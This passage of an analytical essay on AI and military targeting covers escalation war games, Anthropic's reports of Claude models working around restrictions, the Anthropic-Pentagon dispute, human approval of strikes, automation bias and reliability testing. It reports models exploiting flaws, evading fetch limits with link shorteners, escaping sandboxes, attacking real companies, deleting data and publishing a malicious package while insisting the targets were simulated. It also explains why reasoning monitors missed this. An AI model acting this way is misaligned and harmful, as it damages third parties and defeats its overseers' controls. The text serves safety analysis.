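*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same sensitivity. It repeats an earlier war game with two simple, non-technical changes and finds substantially less escalation. The paper therefore argues that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. This is a fair criticism of studies that condemn the whole technology after testing a model with a careless prompt. The result is less reassuring about whether prohibitions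 will hold, because if a few sentences can make a model less likely to escalate, a few others, perhaps in an intelligence report it reads during use, may undo the effect.

These games differ most from a deployed system in the actions available to the model. Payne gave the models a nuclear option to see whether they would take it. A military that didn't want a model to launch nuclear weapons would not connect it to any. The games are more informative about advice, where the model can write anything and a person decides what to do with it.

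### Models that worked around a restriction

Games use fictional stakes, but Anthropic has also published evidence from cases in which its models acted on real computers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from 9 October, groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form, as in Philadelphia;
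- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches webpages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring caught such behaviour. It says the new tools blocked every case it had described.

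The shortened links illustrate a limit that software can check but that misses its purpose. A rule about web addresses is easy to enforce, but the people who wrote it care about the page the address leads to. The battery's rule about transponder codes has the same problem.

The October cases show that these workarounds happen, but not how often. Anthropic investigated itself and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed.

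Earlier, in September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment, so it did. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in bounds. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic normally adds to its products.

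Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the exercise's fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, and almost never checked whether it was. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This resembles what happened at Kunduz, where a crew matched a hospital to a description of another building. When researchers reran parts of the task with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer orders would have helped in this case.

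They would have helped less with Claude Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic reran the task from various points, editing the evidence to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

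Armed forces run exercises on the same equipment they use in war, so an agent could mistake a live engagement for a drill and fire on an aircraft without recognizing that people are aboard. Including "this is not an exercise" in the prompt may not be enough to correct the mistake.

The company also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. This is a common-cause failure, like those of the battery's filter, so a classifier for engagement orders should get the radar data and flight plans directly rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

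All of this is limited evidence about weapons. The models were told to attack something in the tests, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It searched 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as severe. However, people would also instruct a model to attack something in a weapon system, so evidence from ordinary use provides little reassurance about the battery.

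### What a 3% rate would mean for a prohibition

Newer models do better in tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Another test places models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that the model was less likely to escape in controlled tests.

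A thirteenfold improvement within one family of models is impressive. For the battery, the equivalent of this test would be an agent that isn't supposed to sign launch orders but finds the signing key in a shared folder. If it used the key in 3.1% of such situations, independently each time, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a violation would be

0.969^*n*.

The chance that Mythos 5.2 commits no violation falls to one half after 22 situations and to about 4% after 100. For that chance to be 99% after 100 situations, its violation rate would have to be about one in 10,000, some 300 times lower than it is.

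The calculation could be too pessimistic. The 3.1% applies only when the sandbox has a hole to use, and a well-built sandbox may have none. For example, the battery's engineers could keep the key in a separate device that the agent can't reach. Trying to use an outside file is also much less serious than attacking an airliner, and a model that tries to use the file in 3.1% of scenarios might attack an airliner far less often, though nobody has published a rate for such attacks.

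It could also be too optimistic, because failures may not be independent. Suppose that a test has 1,000 scenarios, and that the model always breaks out in 31 of them and never in the other 969. Its average is still 3.1%. An owner whose campaign resembles the 969 would see no violations for years, but if conditions changed to match one of the 31, the agent would break the rule every time. A published average can't distinguish this model from one that fails at random, so a buyer should ask for the results of each scenario, repeated many times. (Models that recognise a test may also behave better in it than they would in use.)

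Either way, at a rate of this size, the model's own restraint is useful as an extra safeguard on top of limits that it can't change. Anthropic seems to take a similar view of its models. It believes the September incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, but adds that Claude should behave properly even when other safeguards fail.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

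In 2026, a public dispute arose over whether models like these are good enough to control weapons. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In negotiations over how the department could use Claude, the company wanted assurances that its models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

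In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not object to them in principle. He argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for such weapons and would put troops and civilians at risk. The company offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

Later that month the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

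Anthropic's best argument is technical. The company trains the models, runs the tests and reads the transcripts, so it is in a good position to know how they fail. Its published results support the argument. A battery needs an error rate of about one in ten million decisions to have a 99% chance of completing a campaign without an error, while the best available figures for language models breaking a restriction under temptation are around 3%. These are different kinds of failure, but differences in measurement probably don't explain the whole gap. A manufacturer that believes its product will fail in a particular use also has good reason not to sell it for that purpose.

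The department's best argument is that elected governments and their commanders, rather than companies, answer for the use of force, and that the law of war and Directive 3000.09 already limit what they may do. A supplier that disagrees with a lawful mission could retrain its model to refuse, and the customer might not find out until the model refused. In the court case, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this concern, writing for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to keep it from performing national-security functions. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the opinion.

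This argument has some merit even for people who share Anthropic's doubts. A refusal at the wrong moment can also be a disaster, as it was in effect aboard the *Stark*, and a customer can't plan around limits that it can't inspect. But the argument doesn't make the models more reliable. If the department is entitled to decide whether a language model may direct a weapon, it is also responsible for showing that the weapon will spare the people it must not harm.

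Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so even a final ruling probably won't settle whether language models can be trusted with weapons.

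### The terms other laboratories accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those policies as they stood at signing, so the department can't loosen the restriction by rewriting them. The company also kept control of its safety software, arranged for cleared employees to stay involved, and limited deployment to the cloud.

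xAI accepted the department's "all lawful use" standard for classified work. In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let its models be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that Google's models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

OpenAI's prohibition is conditional, so its strength depends on the condition. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, a weapon that passed the directive's review might satisfy the contract while choosing its own targets. Google's wording, if the report is accurate, is even weaker, because it describes an intention and leaves the government to decide what oversight is appropriate.

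Restricting the model to the cloud may be a stronger safeguard than either clause. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so a model that runs only in a data centre can't power one. This is probably right for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio. The restriction is a weaker safeguard for the battery, which stays beside an airfield and could connect to a data centre by cable.

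## Human approval before an irreversible action

OpenAI's and Google's terms with the Pentagon, like most policies on military AI, rely on human control or oversight to prevent wrongful attacks. But requiring approval prevents a wrongful attack only if the reviewer refuses when the system is wrong; otherwise, it only creates a record of who was responsible.

The difference can be large. The battery's classifier flags 298 tracks in a campaign, 100 of them innocent. Suppose an operator has to approve every launch, but examines only a share *v* of the flagged tracks and approves the rest unseen. If a proper examination reveals an innocent aircraft with probability *d*, the expected number of wrongful engagements is

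100 × (1 − *v* × *d*).

With *d* = 0.95, that is 5 if the operator examines every track and 52.5 if the operator examines half of them. In the second case, better displays that raised *d* to 0.99 would prevent only two more.

### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer can refuse at the right moment only if they have enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the machine, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

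A human operator, like a run-time filter, needs evidence that is independent of the classifier, because an operator who sees only the classifier's own track file can't catch bad data.

People with formal authority to stop an action must be able to use it in practice. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises research on organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. Anyone in these organisations can raise an alarm and halt operations. The organisations also study near misses and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. The US Navy adopted these practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655.

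Penalties can undo all of this. Suppose that refusing a genuine target costs a reviewer one unit of blame, and that approving an attack on civilians costs 20, but only if somebody investigates, which happens with probability *q*. A reviewer who cared only about blame would approve whenever the probability that the target is genuine exceeds

20*q* / (1 + 20*q*).

If the military investigates every strike, that threshold is 0.95. If it investigates one in 20, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the reviewer will approve any strike that seems more likely to be right than wrong. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek he thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

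Some settings can't meet the conditions. Dietterich cites 15 police deployments of face recognition in South Wales, which found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Office staff could check every alarm carefully, but an officer with a body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, could not. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it can't work reliably.

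### 86 seconds for each target

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single reviewer who never slept would have had about 86 seconds for each target. With *N* reviewers on duty at any moment, *T* targets a day and *k* checks per target, the time for each check is

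*t* = 86,400 × *N* / (*T* × *k*).

A reasonable minimum might be five checks: what the target is, how old the evidence is, whether the place is on a no-strike list, who else is nearby, and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. In the last column of the table, two people do each check.

| Reviewers on duty | One check per target | Five checks | Five checks, each done twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
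| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |

At 1,000 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each of those ten checks would require about 70 people on duty at all times, or about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of trained analysts, but not many for a force that can hit that many targets. A shortage of review time therefore results partly from decisions about staffing and pace, which commanders can change.

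The 86-second figure is an illustration, because the Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets or for how long. Planners also prepare many targets months or years ahead. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the windows for review are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

Averages also hide bursts, which matter more for the battery. If 40 doubtful tracks appear in ten minutes and each takes the operator a minute, 30 will still be waiting by then.

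### Automation bias

Even with enough time, people tend to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Psychologists call this automation bias. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice.

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

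An experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, published in 2024, more closely resembles targeting. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of the pictures as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, doing so about two-thirds of the time in the larger of two studies. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

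Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experienced people miss many of them. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

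Newer AI has not removed the problem. In a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a large language model. Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of their cases scored 73.3%. Language models might make the bias worse, because they can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

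None of these experiments tested trained targeting officers on a system like Maven. Officers may be more careful than students because lives depend on their decisions, or less careful because they are tired and under fire. The experiments do show that a reviewer may approve a machine's wrong answer even when they could have found the right one alone.

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of a machine's errors as those errors become rarer. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for particular objects missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If reviewers of targets behave similarly, they would miss 3.5 errors per 100 proposals from a machine that is wrong half the time and 0.3 from one that is wrong 1% of the time, so the more accurate machine would still be much safer.

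### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Humans also approved the shot that destroyed the RAF Tornado in 2003. On the night of 22 March, the jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification request, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

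The RAF's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had followed their rules. It blamed a combination of causes:

- The computer's broad criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have.
- The rules of engagement and firing doctrine allowed the crew to fire on the strength of that classification.
- Training had taught the crew to react to generic threats, with little practice at recognising false alarms.
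- The battery was operating on its own, without its full communications equipment.
- The jet's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode.
- The routes and airspace rules meant to keep returning aircraft safe did not protect this one.

The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost none of the other conditions were met. Their only evidence of a missile was the computer's classification, and if it had been right, they might have died by holding fire. The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

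Eleven days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings quotes. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Army's studies of these incidents, argues that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that usually outperforms them and stepping in when it doesn't.

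Learned systems could spread such an error further. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) points out that every post running the same model would make the same mistake. Asking a second battery for confirmation would then provide no new evidence.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to Just Security, a legal journal. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Stewart and Ali report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) that Iranian officials put it above 175. Archived copies of the school's website show that the school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United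 States carried out the strike, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

The US government has not accepted this account. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the missile was American. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise-missile base.

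Officials have told reporters much more, mostly anonymously:

- Central Command made the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to two sources whom Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore of CNN quote on the investigation's preliminary findings.
- An analyst had doubted the target's accuracy as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating it. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, cites this reporting in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth.
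- Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Two Israeli officials said that American planners had not cross-checked the target with Israel's military, in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
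- Officials described "a cascade of preventable failures" to Bloomberg News in September, including cuts to civilian-protection staff, a compressed schedule and too much reliance on AI.

The companies have said little that would settle the matter. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

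As of 26 November, the Pentagon still had not published its findings. The public doesn't know who last reviewed the target, for how long, or what evidence they saw. Nor does it know whether Maven or Claude ranked, described or even processed the entry for the school. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit (95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). Four months later, the AP's reporters still could not establish how many munitions struck the school. CNN has reported that the military delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what procedures others have for reviewing it afterwards.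 Answers to both questions would be more useful than another assurance that a person made the decision.

If the officials' account is right, the error didn't require any AI. An old database entry also led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The strike is therefore weak evidence that AI mistakes schools for military bases. AI may still have contributed by speeding up the work or by including an old record in a convincing recommendation. Feldstein similarly argues that a design flaw can cause outsized problems when a machine does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

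The reported account also shows why repeated approval can fail. If each revalidation consulted the same record, five would be no more likely than one to catch an error in it. Reviewers needed evidence from outside the database, such as a recent satellite image or the school's own website. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to meet the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions.

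### Why decision-support systems escape the directive

Directive 3000.09 would not have required a senior review of Maven's part in such a strike. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Maven is neither, since it recommends targets and a person decides. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates a person has approved doesn't choose its own target either. Each part of the chain can therefore stay outside the review for autonomous weapons, even if software did most of the choosing. (The law of war still applies to all of it.)

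In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this gap rests on a false assumption that decision support systems preserve human judgment because they don't fire weapons. In their example, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list and asks the software for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only nearby forces, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius. The officers then weigh the risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. They are making a real decision, but the software has already settled which target they are discussing.

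The memo proposes that the Pentagon extend the directive to these systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage. The systems would keep readable logs of their reasoning. Lawyers would review the systems as a means or method of warfare. The memo also asks for more testing, purchasing standards and training.

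Accountability and legal review would be clear improvements. Careful review at every stage is harder to guarantee, because requiring a signature doesn't give reviewers more time. With ten reviewers, 1,000 targets a day and five stages, each review would still last less than three minutes. The directive would also need to set a minimum time per review or a maximum number of targets per reviewer, because otherwise a busy headquarters could comply by approving targets faster.

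Logs of a model's reasoning help investigators, but they are not independent evidence for the reviewer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a system may give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

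### The case against relying on approval

People also shoot the wrong target when no machine has advised them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts showed that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos had authority, experience and what looked like three independent sources, but he authorised them to fire on the wrong target, and two Rangers were wounded.

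Defenders of autonomous weapons could fairly ask why a frightened person should make the final decision when the machine has better sensors. Their argument is strongest if the machine makes fewer wrongful engagements alone than with a human reviewer. That can happen, because a frightened reviewer may override a correct decision to hold fire, much as the *Vincennes* crew fired despite contrary evidence in their own ship's data.

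Ramos draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a machine can't judge intent among civilians and rubble, though AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports. He accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. He seems right about finding an object in the sky but too optimistic about identifying whose it is. The Tornado and Flight 655 were both easy to see on radar, and both were misidentified.

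The other objection is that there may not be time for a person to approve each shot. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second may first appear on a ship's radar about 25 kilometres away, 83 seconds before impact. If tracking takes 20 seconds and the ship's own missile needs 30 to reach it, a person has about half a minute to decide. Against a faster missile, or several at once, a person has no time at all, and requiring approval for each shot would mean losing the ship.

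In these cases a person can approve a type of engagement in advance. A commander might allow the battery to fire by itself at ballistic missiles in one sector for one night. The commander then has hours to consider the decision, but nobody reviews each track. This is safe only if innocent aircraft can't end up in the approved category. The category "anti-radiation missile" didn't meet that condition in 2003, because a descending Tornado fitted it. A category based on physical limits, such as an object falling faster than any aircraft can fly, would be much safer.

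### Designing approval that can stop a strike

Designers can build some of the reviewer's conditions into the system. The table covers whether four common remedies would have helped in the two cases. The Minab column is based on what officials told reporters.

| Remedy | Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind second review: another person judges the target without seeing the first answer | Unlikely, with a minute to decide and only one source of data | Yes, if the second reviewer used something other than the old record |
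| Required evidence: the system rejects an approval without a recent, independent source | Yes, but it would also have stopped the crew from firing at a real missile | Probably, if nobody could bypass it |
| Delay before the irreversible step | Probably, according to the board's view of reclassification | Only if somebody used the time to check |
| Ability to abort after launch | Unlikely, given the short flight of the interceptor | Possibly, since operators can redirect modern Tomahawks in flight |

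In a blind review, the second reviewer must not see the first reviewer's decision. Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, catches 80% of wrong targets. If their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. But if the second reviewer sees the first approval, copies it 70% of the time and otherwise judges independently, about 15% get through. For the battery's 100 innocent aircraft, that would mean about 15 wrongful engagements instead of 4.

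In Holbrook's experiment, participants gave their own answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. This suggests that recording the reviewer's first judgment isn't enough if the reviewer can then change it to match the machine's. If that first judgment disagrees with the machine's, the system should treat it as a refusal and send the case to somebody who has new evidence.

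Evidence requirements work best when software enforces them while the system is running. For example, software can withhold a building's coordinates if the latest image of it is older than a set limit. The reported warnings about Minab seem to have been advice that people could dismiss. A senior officer outside the targeting team should have to approve any exception.

An article in Small Wars Journal suggests that the screen should show, next to a score of 92%, how far off such scores tend to be, say 15 percentage points, and how old the sensor data is. An operator would then know that perhaps only 77% of such targets are hostile.

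Delay does little harm when the target can't move. A building that has been on a list since 2019 can wait another day for a new photograph. Commanders may have good reason not to pause on the first morning of an attack that has to hit everything at once, before the enemy disperses, but they could take the photograph the week before. For an air-defense battery, even a ten-second delay may be too dangerous against a missile but well worth it against a slow aircraft that is still far away.

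An abort option is useful only if someone keeps checking after launch. Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructed the Minab attack, found that US forces could have reassessed their mistake between the first news reports and later strikes. That would have required making someone responsible for reading those reports and passing them to people who could stop the next missile.

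### Signs that approval has become routine

An outside inspector can often tell from the records whether approval is working, without judging any single strike. These signs would be worrying:

- *Reviewers refuse less often than the machine is wrong.* An operator who refuses 2% of the battery's 298 flagged tracks refuses six, so at least 94 of the 100 innocent aircraft must have got through.
- *Hard cases take no longer than easy ones.* A reviewer who spends the same time on a tank in a desert and a building in a city is probably not examining either.
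- *Reviewers approve without opening the evidence.* Software can log whether anybody looked at the image.
- *Refusals fall when the pace rises.* The machine is unlikely to become more accurate during a raid.
- *Planted errors get through.* Supervisors can add known wrong targets to the queue, with the weapon disconnected from them, and count how many the reviewers catch.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because staff may send up only good proposals. Rumsfeld approved every strike sent to him in 2003, which could mean that staff prepared the proposals carefully or that his review would not have stopped a bad one. The best way to distinguish the two is to plant errors in some proposals and see whether the reviewer catches them.

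Israeli intelligence officers described several of these signs to +972 Magazine in 2024. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target from an AI system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although officers believed the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Israel's military disputed this account and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

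When warning signs appear, somebody has to be able to stop using the system. Small Wars Journal recommends deciding in advance which commanders may suspend it, how their units will return to manual work, and how to preserve the logs. Units also have to practise the manual work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to a machine can lose the skill to assess a target themselves, and a headquarters may then keep a faulty system running because nobody knows how to work without it.

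## Testing and proving that the system will hold

Suppose the battery now has written conditions, a trained classifier, a run-time filter and an operator with time to refuse. Testers must decide whether it meets its specification, which allows at most a 1% chance of shooting down any friendly or civilian aircraft in a campaign. The obvious method is to run many tests and count the wrongful engagements. A good battery will have none, so the testers need to know how much a count of zero proves.

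### What a clean record shows

If the battery makes a wrongful engagement on each track with probability *p*, independently, the chance of *n* tracks without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually want 95% confidence, which means ruling out every *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper limit of

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, for example, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000.

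To keep expected wrongful engagements below 0.01 over a campaign of 100,000 tracks, the battery must wrongly engage fewer than one track in ten million. Showing that takes 30 million trials without a wrongful engagement, the equivalent of 300 campaigns. If one occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 47 million. A battery that only just met the specification would fail the 30-million-trial test 95% of the time, and a battery would have to be nearly 30 times better than the specification requires to have a 90% chance of passing.

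Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one. They concluded that testing can't establish failure rates this low.

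They allowed one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. The battery partly qualifies, because a computer that replays 100 tracks a second gets through 30 million in three and a half days. But the testers need 30 million different tracks, each with a known identity, and no air force has that many from the war it is about to fight.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record predicts. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has a chance of

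*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for a further time *t*. After one clean campaign, the chance that the next is also clean is only 50%. A 99% chance takes 99 clean campaigns. (This is fewer than 300 because it is a best guess rather than a limit that holds with 95% confidence.)

A strong prior belief that the system is reliable would reduce the amount of testing needed, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that the next failure is at least a million hours away. The assessor essentially has to believe that before testing starts. A supplier's reputation doesn't justify so much confidence. By similar reasoning, even if a supplier's last ten systems all met the standard, the chance that the next one will is only 11 in 12.

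Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the frequent faults appear first. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

All these figures depend on assumptions, and the battery's owners should check each one:

- **The tests resemble use.** The tracks have to be a fair sample of those the battery will meet, with the right share of emergencies and of enemy tricks.
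- **The trials are independent.** If testers replay 300,000 recordings 100 times each with slightly different noise, they have something closer to 300,000 trials than 30 million. The limit is then one in 100,000, or one wrongful engagement per campaign.
- **The failure rate stays constant.** The software, the sensors and the surroundings must not change.
- **Somebody can tell when the system has failed.**

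The last assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, so assessors have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. The battery's testers face the same difficulty when an operator refuses a launch and the aircraft flies away unidentified. Testers also need to know the type of each failure, since a log that lists only "four errors" could mean that the battery missed four drones or that it launched at airliners four times. Salako and Muhammad show that records without this detail can make a system look safer than it is, even to an assessor who tries to use them cautiously.

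### Searching for failures

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was. The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary runs, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that the truck crashes in fewer than about one in 670 runs.

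The team then used two search methods. Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learner to choose the noise, rewarding it for crashes and for noise that is likely to occur. After training, it caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the crashes tended to be variations on one pattern. The other method trains a diffusion model, a type of model used to generate images, on the most dangerous noise found so far. It caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved noise that was much more likely to occur. Four of the nine were physically unavoidable by the time the danger was clear, and the other five resulted from planner errors.

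Finding crashes this way is cheap (between two and 52 cents of computing per crash in the final runs) and very useful to engineers, who can examine each crash and correct its cause. The search doesn't measure how often the truck would crash on a road. Warner and colleagues assumed that sensor noise follows a bell-shaped distribution that widens with distance, and they treat this as the worst noise a sensor may produce and still meet its specification. A search of the battery would need a similar assumption about how radar tracks can go wrong, and it would find only failures that the assumption allows. Finding no failures wouldn't prove that the battery is safe, because the search may have been poor.

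### Importance sampling

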